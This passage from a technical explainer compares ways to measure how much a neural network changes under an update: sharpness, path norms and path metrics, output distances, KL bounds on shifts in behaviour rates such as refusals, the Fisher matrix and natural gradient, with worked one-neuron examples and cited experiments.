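Da Silva and colleagues tested the measure on diagonal linear networks, the same 72 CLIP models, and 35 of the BERT models. They correlated it with the generalization gap, whereas the main 2023 results concern test error.

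| Models | Adaptive | Geodesic, proportional metric | Geodesic, mixed metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 diagonal linear networks | −0.68 | −0.83 | −0.86 |
| 72 CLIP models on ImageNet | −0.41 | −0.71 | −0.70 |
| 35 BERT models on MNLI | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.38 |

The correlations are stronger in every row, and the two metrics roughly agree. A value of $-0.71$ means that the sharper CLIP model had the smaller gap in about 85 percent of pairs, which is the opposite of what the flatness hypothesis predicts. Only the BERT models show the expected sign, and the evidence there is weaker. Their values of 0.28 and 0.38 are unlikely to be pure chance, since $\tau$ would have a standard deviation of about 0.12 across 35 models if sharpness and the gap were unrelated. But these models had almost the same accuracy on MNLI, so the measure is ranking very small differences.

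The negative correlation for diagonal networks, which is for worst-case measures, does not necessarily contradict the positive correlation of about 0.8 in the earlier paper, which is for an average-case measure. Andriushchenko and colleagues had found that the two kinds of measure can rank such networks in opposite orders.

Da Silva and colleagues write that sharpness has limited use as a predictor until someone can explain why the sign of its relationship with generalization varies between tasks. They suspect that the data play a role that their framework leaves out. Training error may also contribute, since it is part of the generalization gap and also affects measured sharpness. A model that fits the training examples closely tends to have small gradients on them, which lowers its measured sharpness. Their results make a good case that attention symmetries had hidden a relationship, but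 not that flatness is good for generalization.

Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, pair ordinary sharpness with the norm of the weights. Their upper bound on the error of a small transformer has one term that grows with sharpness and another that grows with the norm. They note that simple rescalings that reduce one often increase the other, so the combination is more robust than sharpness alone. This is true of normalized weights, where multiplying by $c$ multiplies the squared norm by $c^2$ and divides the curvature by $c^2$. But in the one-neuron network, the squared norm and the largest eigenvalue are both $u^2 + v^2$, so they rise together and the combination favors balanced weights. Their theorem also assumes that training finds weights whose norm and sharpness are no greater than those of a solution they build by hand. In their experiments,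 the learned solutions were lower on both by roughly a factor of 100.

### Loss near one point

Even a fully invariant sharpness describes one network and the loss in a small region around it. It doesn't take the updated network as an input, so it can be informative about a particular update only if the update stays inside that region.

Actual updates often go beyond the radius within which sharpness is measured. In the ImageNet experiments described above, Andriushchenko and colleagues' main results use a radius of 0.002, which lets each weight change by at most 0.2 percent. For BERT, the limit was 0.05 percent. In *TopoTuner*, fine-tuning changed a Qwen model's individual weights by 12.57 percent on average, more than sixty times the ImageNet limit.

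Extrapolating from the small region can fail completely, because a ReLU neuron that is switched off contributes nothing to the curvature. Suppose a network contains the neuron $100\max(0, x - b)$ with $b = 1.1$, and the only training input is $x = 1$. The neuron's output and its first and second derivatives are all 0 there. An update that lowers $b$ to 0.9 switches the neuron on and adds 10 to the network's output. A worst-case search would find this change if it covered changes of up to 20 percent, but not if it were limited to 2 percent.

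A network's behavior can also change while its loss stays the same. Suppose the two-input network $f(x) = v\max(0, u \cdot x)$, with $u = (2, 1)$ and $v = 2$, has one training example, $(1, 1)$ with target 6. Moving $u$ in a straight line to $(1, 2)$ keeps the output at $(1, 1)$ equal to 6, so the loss and its curvature in this direction stay at zero. But the output at $(1, 0)$ falls from 4 to 2. The two networks compute different functions, so no rescaling connects them, and removing symmetries wouldn't reveal the change. Adding $(1, 0)$ to the training data would, but someone would have to know that this input matters.

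## Path norms and path metrics

Unlike sharpness, the path metric compares two networks directly and needs no data. It replaces each network's weights with a list of products of weights, in which any rescaling cancels out. For many ReLU networks, the distance between the two lists limits how much the outputs can differ on any input of a given size.

### The path vector

Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons called A and B, and one output:

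$$f(x) = 2\max(0,\, 2x_1 + x_2) + 3\max(0,\, x_1 - x_2)$$

Hidden neuron A has incoming weights $(2, 1)$ and outgoing weight 2. Hidden neuron B has incoming weights $(1, -1)$ and outgoing weight 3. A path runs from an input through a hidden neuron to the output, so this network has four paths. The last column shows the result of multiplying A's incoming weights by 100 and dividing its outgoing weight by 100.

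| Path | Product of its weights | Product after rescaling A |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ → A → output | 2 × 2 = 4 | 200 × 0.02 = 4 |
| $x_2$ → A → output | 1 × 2 = 2 | 100 × 0.02 = 2 |
| $x_1$ → B → output | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1 × 3 = 3 |
| $x_2$ → B → output | −1 × 3 = −3 | −1 × 3 = −3 |

The list of products is the path vector, here $\Phi(\theta) = (4, 2, 3, -3)$. A path that passes through a neuron enters it once and leaves it once, so rescaling the neuron multiplies the path's product by the rescaling factor and divides it by the same factor, which cancels out. In a deeper network, the same cancellation happens at every hidden neuron along the path. A bias starts its own path, so the path vector of $v\max(0, ux + b)$ is $(uv, bv)$.

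The path vector doesn't determine the output by itself, because the ReLUs switch some neurons off. Let $a_p(\theta, x)$ be 1 if every hidden neuron on path $p$ is active at the input $x$, and 0 otherwise. Let $x_p$ be the input value where the path starts, or 1 if it starts at a bias. For a network with one output,

$$f_\theta(x) = \sum_p a_p(\theta, x)\; x_p\; \Phi_p(\theta)$$

At the input $(2, 1)$, both neurons are active and the output is $4 \times 2 + 2 \times 1 + 3 \times 2 - 3 \times 1 = 13$. At $(1, 2)$, B's weighted sum is $-1$, so only the paths through A contribute and the output is $4 \times 1 + 2 \times 2 = 8$. Rescaling multiplies a neuron's weighted sum by a positive number, which can't switch the neuron on or off, so it also leaves the set of active paths unchanged. While the same paths are active, the output is a linear function of the path vector.

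### The path norm

The path norm is the sum of the absolute values of the path products:

$$\lVert \Phi(\theta) \rVert_1 = \sum_p |\Phi_p(\theta)|$$

For the network above, it is $4 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 12$. The idea goes back to *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, in which Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015) asked which limits on the weights also limit how complicated a function a network can learn. One option is to limit the norm of each neuron's incoming weights, which they showed amounts to limiting a norm of the path products in ReLU networks.

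*Path-SGD* (Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro, 2015) showed that the path norm is the smallest value, over all rescalings, of a simple measure of weight size. This measure is the largest sum of absolute incoming weights at any neuron, raised to the power of the number of weight layers. In the example, we can rescale A and B so that the sum is $\sqrt{12} \approx 3.46$ at both of them and at the output, and squaring this gives 12. Unlike the minimum weight distance over equivalent weights, this minimum doesn't collapse to zero, because shrinking a neuron's incoming weights enlarges its outgoing ones.

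A real network has too many paths to list. Ten weight matrices of size $1{,}000 \times 1{,}000$ contain 10 million weights but form $10^{33}$ paths. *Path-conditioned training* (Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval, 2026) reports around $10^{53}$ paths for ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 12 million weights.

Computing the path norm nevertheless takes only one forward pass, with every weight replaced by its absolute value and every input set to 1. In the example, A outputs $2 + 1 = 3$, B outputs $1 + 1 = 2$, and the final output is $2 \times 3 + 3 \times 2 = 12$. Expanding $2 \times (2 + 1) + 3 \times (1 + 1)$ would produce each path product exactly once, but the network adds up the terms at each neuron before it multiplies again.

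In *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks*, Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2023) extended the definition to networks with biases, pooling and skip connections, which carry a layer's output past later layers. They found that the simple forward pass gives the wrong answer for max pooling, because max pooling passes on only its largest input and so leaves out the paths through the others. Replacing the maximum with a sum before the pass corrects this.

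The paths aren't independent of one another. If neuron A also fed another output, four paths would run through it, and the products of any three would determine the fourth (as long as none were zero). In *Capacity Control of ReLU Neural Networks by Basis-path Norm*, Zheng, Meng and colleagues (2018) considered this a flaw in the path norm. They proposed an alternative that uses only a set of independent paths, and reported that it explains generalization better. But every path matters for limiting a change in output, because every active path contributes to the sum.

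### Training with path vectors

Neyshabur and colleagues used the distance between path vectors in a training method. Ordinary gradient descent in effect penalizes the squared Euclidean length of each step, and Path-SGD instead penalizes the squared distance between the old and new path vectors. The exact step is hard to calculate, so the method updates each weight as if the others stayed fixed. For the one-neuron network $f(x) = v\max(0, ux)$, this gives

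$$u \leftarrow u - \frac{\eta}{v^2}\frac{\partial L}{\partial u}, \qquad v \leftarrow v - \frac{\eta}{u^2}\frac{\partial L}{\partial v}$$

In the earlier example with a target of 2 and a learning rate of 0.01, one ordinary step from $(100, 0.01)$ raised the output from 1 to about 101. A Path-SGD step from the same point leads to $(101, 0.0101)$, where the output is 1.0201. From $(1, 1)$, a Path-SGD step leads to $(1.01, 1.01)$, where the output is also 1.0201.

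The Path-SGD paper tested this on four image datasets, using networks with two hidden layers of 4,000 neurons each. Rescaling randomly chosen neurons before training badly hurt gradient descent and AdaGrad, another standard optimizer. Path-SGD's learning curves were identical with and without the rescaling.

Lebeurrier and colleagues use ordinary gradient descent but choose which of the equivalent weights to start from. Under gradient flow in the one-neuron network, the product $uv$ changes $u^2 + v^2$ times as fast as it would if we trained the product directly. This factor is 2 at $(1, 1)$ and about 10,000 at $(100, 0.01)$. In larger networks the factor becomes a matrix, and their method rescales the neurons to bring that matrix close to a multiple of the identity. On CIFAR-10, they reached the baseline's accuracy in two-thirds as many epochs (passes through the training data).

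### A limit on the change in output

The path metric is the sum of the absolute differences between two networks' path products. Gonon and colleagues proved that it limits the difference in output, provided that no weight is positive in one network and negative in the other:

$$\lVert f_\theta(x) - f_{\theta'}(x) \rVert_1 \;\le\; \max(\lVert x \rVert_\infty, 1)\; \lVert \Phi(\theta) - \Phi(\theta') \rVert_1$$

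The 1 in the maximum accounts for paths that start at biases. Unlike the classical Lipschitz bound, this bound has no factor for width, depth or the size of the weight matrices. It holds for fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks, including those with pooling, skip connections and batch normalization.

The one-neuron network with a single input has one path, whose product is $uv$. Moving from $(1, 1)$ to $(100, 0.01)$ leaves the product at 1, so the path metric is 0. Adding 0.1 to $v$ raises the product to 1.1 at $(1, 1)$ and to 11 at $(100, 0.01)$, so the path metric is 0.1 for the first step and 10 for the second. These values equal the changes in output at $x = 1$. The path metric is also 0.1 between $(1, 1)$ and $(100, 0.011)$, which are 99 apart in Euclidean distance, because rescaling either network separately doesn't change the metric.

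In the fine-tuning step at the start of this article, from $(2, 1, 2)$ to $(2.1, 1.2, 1.8)$, the path vector changes from $(4, 2)$ to $(3.78, 2.16)$, so the path metric is $0.22 + 0.16 = 0.38$. Of the four inputs tried there, the output changed most at $(1, 0)$, by 0.22. At $(1, -1)$, the output falls from 2 to 1.62, a change equal to the path metric, so no smaller bound holds for all inputs with coordinates between $-1$ and 1.

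The metric also detects the change that sharpness missed at the end of the previous section, where $u$ moved from $(2, 1)$ to $(1, 2)$ with $v = 2$. The path vector moves from $(4, 2)$ to $(2, 4)$, a path distance of 4. For inputs with coordinates between $-1$ and $1$, the output changes by at most 3, which it reaches at $(1, -0.5)$ and $(-0.5, 1)$.

 

The proof starts from the formula for the output. If the same paths are active in both networks, the outputs differ by $\sum_p a_p x_p (\Phi_p(\theta) - \Phi_p(\theta'))$. Each $a_p$ is 0 or 1, so the absolute difference is at most the largest $|x_p|$ times the path metric.

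Usually some neurons switch on or off between the two networks. Gonon and colleagues therefore connect the two weight settings by a continuous route, along which weight $i$ at time $t$ is

$$\theta_i(t) = \mathrm{sgn}(\theta_i)\; |\theta_i|^{1-t}\; |\theta_i'|^{t}$$

For any given input, neurons switch only finitely many times along this route. The simple argument applies between switches, and adding up the pieces shows that the total distance the path products travel limits the total change in output.

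That total could exceed the path metric if a product went up and came back down. On a straight line from $(u, v) = (1, 4)$ to $(4, 1)$, for example, the product rises from 4 to 6.25 at the midpoint and then returns to 4. On Gonon and colleagues' route, the midpoint is $(2, 2)$ and the product stays at 4. No product on their route both rises and falls, so the total change in each product equals the difference between its starting and ending values. A continuity argument extends this result to weights that are zero.

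### Weights that change sign

The sign condition is necessary even for one neuron. The settings $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ both have a path product of 1, so the path metric between them is zero. But $(1, 1)$ computes $\max(0, x)$ and $(-1, -1)$ computes $-\max(0, -x)$, so at $x = 2$ their outputs are 2 and 0. Without the sign condition, no constant multiple of the path metric can bound this difference.

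Pruning, which sets weights to zero, satisfies the condition, and so does rounding that never carries a weight past zero. A small enough training step also satisfies it if no weight is zero, but how small the step must be depends on the weight closest to zero. Among millions of weights, some are likely to be very close to zero, so an ordinary fine-tuning run will probably flip some signs.

We can still get a bound by using an intermediate network, in which each weight has its new value if its sign hasn't flipped and is zero if it has. The theorem applies between the old and intermediate networks and between the intermediate and new ones, so the sum of the two path distances bounds the change. Gonon and colleagues use this approach to recover a version of the classical bound that allows sign changes. Between $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, the intermediate network is $(0, 0)$ and the sum is $1 +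 1 = 2$, compared with a true change of 1 at $x = 1$. When $(0.001, 1)$ changes to $(-0.001, 1)$, the sum is only 0.002.

### Computing the metric

The forward pass that gives the path norm doesn't give the path metric, because the absolute value has to be taken of each path's difference separately. Two forward passes do give a lower limit, the difference between the two path norms:

$$\bigl|\, \lVert\Phi(\theta)\rVert_1 - \lVert\Phi(\theta')\rVert_1 \,\bigr| \;\le\; \lVert\Phi(\theta) - \Phi(\theta')\rVert_1$$

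When the signs match and no path product grows in absolute value, the two sides are equal. Pruning meets these conditions, and so does rounding every weight toward zero. For example, rounding $(2.1, 1.2, 1.8)$ toward zero gives $(2, 1, 1)$. The path norm falls from 5.94 to 3, and the path metric equals that drop, 2.94. Rounding every weight away from zero also makes the two sides equal, with the networks' roles exchanged. Rounding to the nearest value generally doesn't, because it enlarges some weights and shrinks others.

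Fine-tuning also moves weights in both directions, and then the lower limit can be badly misleading. When the path vector moves from $(4, 2)$ to $(2, 4)$, both path norms are 6 and their difference is zero, but the path metric is 4. A safety guarantee needs an upper limit. Gonon and colleagues provide one by first rescaling each network so that the absolute incoming weights of every hidden neuron add up to 1. If $N(\theta)$ denotes the rescaled weights, then

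$$\lVert\Phi(\theta) - \Phi(\theta')\rVert_1 \le \bigl(W^2 + \min(\lVert\Phi(\theta)\rVert_1, \lVert\Phi(\theta')\rVert_1)\, L W\bigr)\, \lVert N(\theta) - N(\theta') \rVert_\infty$$

Here $W$ is the largest width and $L$ can be taken as the number of hidden layers. For the fine-tuning step with a path metric of 0.38, this gives about 0.95. The path norm appears as a factor on the right, so the limit becomes very loose when the path norm is large. Gonon and colleagues leave a comparison of the upper and lower limits to future work.

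### A pruning experiment

Pruning is a convenient test because the path metric can be computed exactly. Setting one weight to zero removes every path that contains it, so the path metric equals the sum of those paths' absolute products. Gonon and colleagues use this sum as the weight's score and remove the lowest-scoring weights. The score equals the weight times the derivative of the path norm with respect to it, so one forward and one backward pass give the scores of all the weights. For an input $x$, the output changes by at most the sum of the removed weights' scores times $\max(\lVert x \rVert_\infty, 1)$.

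The usual alternative, magnitude pruning, removes the weights with the smallest absolute values. In the network with neurons A and B, A's incoming weight of 1 has the lowest path score, 2. If we rescale A by 100, this weight still has the lowest score. Magnitude pruning would now remove A's outgoing weight, which has shrunk to 0.02, and disable the whole neuron.

Gonon and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, pruned it, reset the remaining weights to the values they had after the fifth epoch, and retrained it. In some runs they rescaled the trained network before pruning, using a random factor of 1, 128 or 4,096 for each channel (a group of neurons that share weights). The unpruned network was 67.7 percent accurate. The table shows the accuracy after retraining.

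| Share of weights removed | Path scores, with or without rescaling | Magnitude, no rescaling | Magnitude, after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68.6 | 69.0 | 68.8 |
| 20% | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.7 |
| 40% | 68.6 | 68.8 | 63.1 |
| 60% | 67.9 | 68.2 | 57.5 |
| 80% | 66.0 | 66.5 | 15.8 |

Without rescaling, magnitude pruning was 0.2 to 0.5 points more accurate than pruning by path scores at every level. The advantage of path scores is that rescaling can't change which weights they select. The experiment supports using path scores to rank weights, but it doesn't test how tight the bound is, because the networks were retrained after pruning.

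The calculation is fast. On an A100 graphics processor, computing the path norm of a ResNet-18 took 15 milliseconds. Scoring every weight took 32 milliseconds for the ResNet-18, 14 for AlexNet and 61 for VGG-16, which has 138 million weights. By comparison, an ordinary forward pass through the ResNet-18 with 128 images took 142 milliseconds.

### How loose the bound can be

In a 2023 paper, Gonon and colleagues computed the path norm of a publicly available ResNet-18 and got $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. For deeper ResNets, the result was too large for a 32-bit floating-point number. They wanted to use the path norm to get a useful upper bound on the gap between training and test error, which would have required a value of about 10.

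Such a large path norm makes the limit on output changes useless too. Suppose an update shrinks all the weights and biases in the last layer of that ResNet-18 by 1 percent. Every class score and every path product then shrinks by 1 percent, so the path metric is 1 percent of the path norm, or $1.3 \times 10^{28}$. The limit still holds, but it is vastly larger than the actual change in the outputs.

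The path metric is so large because it adds up all the paths as if they were active together and none of their contributions canceled. In practice, many neurons are off at any given input, and positive and negative products largely cancel. A max-pooling neuron with nine inputs passes on only one of them, but the path norm counts the paths through all nine. Gonon and colleagues suggest using only the paths that are active on typical inputs, but the guarantee would then no longer hold for every input. Pruning reduces the path norm somewhat, to about $10^{17}$ for a ResNet-18 after 19 rounds.

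The sum of squared path products is far smaller, and its square root is about 250 for the same public ResNet-18. But the theorem requires the sum of absolute values, and Gonon and colleagues list a version with other norms as an open problem.

The path metric can also be positive between networks that compute the same function, because it removes only the rescaling symmetry. Swapping neurons A and B changes the path vector from $(4, 2, 3, -3)$ to $(3, -3, 4, 2)$, which is a distance of 12. If two neurons both compute $\max(0, x)$, changing their outgoing weights from 3 and 5 to 7 and 1 does not change the function, but the path metric is 8.

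### Transformers

The theorem doesn't cover attention. In a ReLU network, the input affects a path only through the value at the start of the path and whether each unit along it is on or off. In an attention head, the input also determines the proportions in which the head mixes information from different tokens, and these vary continuously. The theorem also doesn't cover the feed-forward layers of many transformers, because they use smooth activations such as SiLU, which lack ReLU's scaling property.

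No path metric for attention seems to exist yet. *Transformative or Conservative?* derives a related result about training. For a single attention head, gradient flow preserves

$$W_Q^\top W_Q - W_K^\top W_K \qquad \text{and} \qquad W_V^\top W_V - W_O W_O^\top$$

These are the matrix versions of $u^2 - v^2$ in the one-neuron network. When the weights satisfy a full-rank condition, every other quantity that gradient flow preserves near those weights is a function of these two. With several heads, the same differences are preserved for each head, but it is unknown whether other quantities are too. The preserved differences restrict how training can move a head among its equivalent weights, but they don't limit how much its output changes. Comparing the products $W_Q W_K^\top$ and $W_V W_O$ before and after an update would remove the symmetries inside each head, much as path products remove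 rescaling. Bounding the change in output would still require a bound on how much the softmax and all the later layers amplify changes in these products.

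## Distances between functions instead of weights

The simplest way to remove every symmetry at once is to run both networks on the same inputs and compare their outputs instead of their weights. This works for any architecture, including transformers, and doesn't require knowing which weight changes leave the outputs unchanged. But it only measures differences on the chosen inputs.

### Comparing outputs

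Let $\mu$ be a probability distribution over inputs, such as the requests that users send to a chat model. The average squared output difference between two networks is

$$D(\theta, \theta') = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu}\, \lVert f_\theta(x) - f_{\theta'}(x) \rVert_2^2$$

Benjamin and colleagues use the square root of this quantity as a distance and estimate it by averaging over a sample of inputs. In the fine-tuning step from $(2, 1, 2)$ to $(2.1, 1.2, 1.8)$, the outputs at the four inputs tried earlier changed by $-0.06$, $-0.22$, $0.16$ and 0. If those inputs are equally likely, the average squared difference is 0.0194 and the distance is about 0.14. The distance would be 0.22 if every input were $(1, 0)$ and 0 if every input were $(-1, 0)$.

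For models that output probabilities, we can compare the old distribution $P$ and the new distribution $Q$ at each input and then average over inputs. KL divergence is one way to compare them. Another is the total variation distance:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) = \tfrac12 \sum_a |P(a) - Q(a)|$$

Total variation equals the largest difference between $P$ and $Q$ in the probability of any set of outcomes, so it always lies between 0 and 1. It is 0.1 for the earlier move from 90 and 10 percent to 80 and 20 percent, which measured 0.037 nats. If the outcomes are whole responses to a prompt, a behavior such as refusing is a set of responses, and total variation is the largest shift in the rate of any behavior, including behaviors nobody thought to test for.

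All these distances are separately invariant. If $g$ and $h$ are symmetry transformations, then $f_{g\theta} = f_\theta$ and $f_{h\theta'} = f_{\theta'}$, so $D(g\theta, h\theta') = D(\theta, \theta')$. The networks $(1, 1)$ and $(100, 0.01)$ are at distance 0 for every choice of inputs. At $x = 1$, the outputs of $(1, 1)$ and $(100, 0.011)$ differ by 0.1, so the networks are at distance 0.1, although their weights are about 99 apart.

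The distance between two classifiers depends on whether we compare their scores before the softmax or their probabilities after it. Adding the same number to all of one network's scores doesn't change its probabilities, but it does change the squared difference between the two networks' scores. Grosse (2021) writes in *Chapter 3* of his course notes on neural network training that there are arguments for comparing scores instead of probabilities, and that nobody had yet directly compared the two approaches in optimization. Probabilities are the safer choice for judging whether a model's behavior changed, because such a shift in the scores doesn't affect them.

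Grosse also points out that the distance between different weights can be zero. This is desirable for equivalent weights, but it also happens when two networks agree on every input that $\mu$ covers and disagree elsewhere. For example, moving $u$ from $(2, 1)$ to $(1, 2)$, as we did earlier, gives a distance of 0 if $(1, 1)$ is the only input.

### What a KL limit guarantees

A limit on KL divergence is also a limit on how much any behavior's rate can change. The link is Pinsker's inequality:

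$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) \le \sqrt{\tfrac12\, \mathrm{KL}(P \,\Vert\, Q)}$$

Suppose an update changes a model's distribution of responses to some prompt by a KL divergence of 0.02 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, the rate of any behavior on that prompt can have shifted by at most $\sqrt{0.02/2} = 0.1$, or 10 percentage points. If the model refused 95 percent of the time before the update, it still refuses at least 85 percent of the time. This bound holds for any architecture, however far the weights moved.

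The proof is short. Sort all possible responses into those that show the behavior and those that don't. Merging outcomes in this way can't increase the KL divergence. Only two probabilities remain, the behavior's old rate $p$ and its new rate $q$. The derivative of their divergence with respect to $q$ is

$$\frac{q - p}{q(1 - q)}$$

Since $q(1-q)$ is at most $\tfrac14$, this derivative is at least $4(q - p)$ in size. Integrating from $p$ to $q$ shows that the divergence is at least $2(q - p)^2$, and solving for $q - p$ gives the inequality.

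For rare behaviors, the two-outcome divergence gives a much tighter limit than Pinsker's 10 points, but it can still allow a large relative increase. If a model gives dangerous instructions in 0.01 percent of its responses to a prompt, a divergence of 0.02 nats allows this rate to rise to about 2 percent, 200 times as high.

The order of the two distributions matters. If we limit $\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\Vert\, P)$, with the new model first, to 0.02 nats, the rate can rise only to about 0.6 percent. If the old model never gave such instructions, $\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\Vert\, P)$ is infinite if the new model ever does, while the same limit on $\mathrm{KL}(P \,\Vert\, Q)$ still allows a rate of 2 percent. A developer worried about behaviors that appear for the first time therefore has a reason to limit $\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\Vert\, P)$. Pinsker's inequality holds for both orders.

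The 0.02 nats is often an average over many prompts. The 10-point limit then applies to a behavior's overall rate across those prompts, but the rate on a single prompt can change much more. A 70-point change on one prompt requires at least $2 \times 0.7^2 = 0.98$ nats on that prompt, so an average of 0.02 nats allows changes that large on up to about 2 percent of prompts.

### Long responses

Language models write one token at a time, and researchers often report the average KL divergence per token. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the divergences add up:

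$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\Vert\, Q) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t} \sim P}\, \mathrm{KL}\bigl(P(\cdot \mid y_{<t}) \,\Vert\, Q(\cdot \mid y_{<t})\bigr)$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. An average of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 0.5 nats over a 500-token response, and Pinsker's inequality then allows a shift of up to $\sqrt{0.25}$, or 50 percentage points, in the probability of any event. At 2,000 tokens the limit reaches 100 points, so it no longer constrains the shift at all. Keeping the limit at 10 points for a 500-token response would require an average of 0.00004 nats per token.

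The 0.5 nats might come from hundreds of tiny changes in wording, or almost entirely from the first token, which often determines whether the model refuses. A fall in the refusal rate from 95 to 50 percent contributes about 0.5 nats. If the other 499 tokens didn't change, the average would be only 0.001 nats per token.

The sum holds only if the preceding tokens are sampled from $P$, meaning that the old model wrote them. If we instead average the divergence over fixed text, such as news articles, Pinsker's inequality does not bound the change in the model's own responses. A small divergence on one set of prompts also does not by itself rule out forgetting on other tasks, which has to be tested by experiment.

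### The Fisher matrix

We can measure the KL divergence between two networks by running both on a suitable set of inputs. But before an optimizer takes a step, it needs to determine which directions in weight space would change the outputs most. For this, we can approximate the divergence with a formula in the weights.

Let $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the network assigns to output $y$ at input $x$, and let $d$ be a small change in the weights. Expanding the logarithm to second order gives

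$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\Vert\, p_{\theta+d}) \approx -\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla \log p_\theta]^\top d \;-\; \tfrac12\, d^\top\, \mathbb{E}[\nabla^2 \log p_\theta]\, d$$

where the expectations are over outputs drawn from the old network. The first term is zero. Probabilities always sum to 1, so their derivatives sum to 0, and $\mathbb{E}[\nabla \log p_\theta]$ is exactly that sum. Minus the expected second derivative is the Fisher information matrix, which also equals the average product of the gradient with itself:

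$$F = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\bigl[\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)^\top\bigr], \qquad \mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac12\, d^\top F d$$

Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, notes that swapping the two distributions leaves this second-order term the same. Their order, which mattered a lot for rare behaviors, therefore does not affect the approximation.

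The one-neuron network outputs a number instead of a probability, so we add noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The KL divergence between two such noisy outputs is half the squared difference between their means. At $x = 1$, with positive $u$, the Fisher matrix and the approximation are

$$F = \begin{bmatrix} v^2 & uv \\ uv & u^2 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \tfrac12\, d^\top F d = \tfrac12\,(v\,du + u\,dv)^2$$

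When $uv = 1$, this matrix equals the Hessian in the sharpness example, because the network there fitted its target exactly. The table compares the approximation with the true divergence for five moves. The last column uses only the diagonal entries of $F$, which are $v^2$ and $u^2$, as elastic weight consolidation (EWC) does.

| Move | True KL (nats) | Fisher | Diagonal Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
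| $(1, 1) \to (1, 1.1)$ | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| $(100, 0.01) \to (100, 0.11)$ | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| $(1, 1) \to (1.1, 1.1)$ | 0.022 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| $(1, 1) \to (2, 0)$ | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| $(1, 1) \to (100, 0.01)$ | 0 | 4,803 | 4,901 |

Both approximations are exact for the steps of 0.1 in $v$, because the output is linear in $v$ when $u$ stays fixed.

The last row is a pure rescaling, so the true divergence is 0. The approximation treats it as one straight jump with $du = 99$ and $dv = -0.99$, so $v\,du + u\,dv = 98.01$, and half the square of that is about 4,800 nats. If the weights instead follow the curve $(t, 1/t)$, every small step has $v\,du + u\,dv = 0$ and contributes nothing. *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (Roy, Miani and colleagues, 2024) uses the same one-neuron example and defines distance by adding up small steps along a path. This correctly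 puts two sets of weights at distance zero if they are connected by a path along which the outputs don't change. However, using this distance requires finding that path among millions of dimensions.

For the move to $(2, 0)$, the approximation makes the opposite error, which is worse for a safety check. The move sets the outgoing weight to zero, so the network outputs 0 for every input, but the approximation gives a divergence of 0. This is because the direction of the move, $(1, -1)$, is tangent at $(1, 1)$ to the curve of equivalent weights that rescaling produces. A straight line in that direction soon leaves the curve.

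Roy and colleagues link this to a practical problem in Bayesian deep learning, where researchers represent uncertainty about a network with a probability distribution over weights around the trained ones. The usual choice is a normal distribution that spreads widely in directions where a matrix like $F$ is zero. Networks sampled from it often fail to fit even the training data. Roy and colleagues attribute this partly to straight-line moves that leave the curved sets of equivalent weights. Sampling along those sets improved the fit.

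Rescaling changes both $d$ and $F$, but the approximation $\tfrac12 d^\top F d$ keeps the same value, as the sharpness expression $\tfrac12 \delta^\top H \delta$ does when $\delta$ and $H$ change together. With the full matrix $F$, the value also stays the same when invertible matrices transform the weights in attention heads. With only the diagonal of $F$, it is still invariant under rescaling but not under these transformations, and the same is true of adaptive sharpness.

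### Natural gradient

An optimizer that wants to lower the loss without changing the outputs too much can minimize

$$\nabla L^\top d + \frac{1}{2\eta}\, d^\top F d$$

The first term is the expected change in loss, and the second penalizes change in the output distribution. Setting the derivative to zero gives $d = -\eta F^{-1} \nabla L$, which is a natural gradient step. Replacing $F$ with the identity matrix gives ordinary gradient descent.

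In the earlier example with a target of 2 and a learning rate of 0.01, one ordinary gradient step led to very different outputs from $(1, 1)$ and $(100, 0.01)$. $F$ has no inverse here, so for the natural gradient step we use the shortest $d$ that satisfies $Fd = -\eta \nabla L$. This step raises the output from 1 to 1.010 at both starting points.

This agreement holds only for small steps. With $\eta = 1$, the same rule gives an output of 2.25 from $(1, 1)$ and 2.00 from $(100, 0.01)$. Grosse (2022) states in *Lecture 3*, from a later edition of his course, that natural gradient steps are invariant to first order under any smooth change of coordinates, and exactly invariant under linear ones. A fixed rescaling is linear, so the outputs would have agreed exactly if $F$ had been invertible. But $F$ was singular and allowed many steps, and the rule chose the one with the shortest Euclidean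 length, which depends on how the weights are scaled.

For large networks, $F$ is usually singular. Martens shows that its rank, the number of independent directions in which it isn't zero, is at most the number of inputs times the rank of the output distribution's own Fisher matrix. For a language model with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, 1,000 sampled token positions give a rank of at most about 150 million. If the model has 8 billion weights, $F$ is zero in at least 98 percent of the independent directions.

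Some of these directions run along symmetries and don't change the output for any input, while others change outputs only outside the 1,000 sampled positions. $F$ is zero for both, so a zero value doesn't show that a change is harmless.

The usual remedy is damping, which replaces $F$ with $F + \lambda I$. Martens argues that this does more than fix numerical problems, because the quadratic approximation is reliable only near the current weights and damping keeps the step small enough to stay in that region. But damping also reintroduces a penalty on Euclidean distance between weights. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\eta = 0.01$, the output in the example therefore rises by 0.0067 from $(1, 1)$ and by 0.0100 from $(100, 0.01)$. More generally, Kristiadi and colleagues note that a damped Fisher matrix no longer represents a distance between output distributions.

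### When the old data are gone

The other use for a formula in the weights is continual learning, where a network learns tasks one after another and may not be able to keep the data from earlier ones. $F$ has a row and a column for every weight, which makes it far too large to store, so EWC stores only its diagonal and a copy of the old weights.

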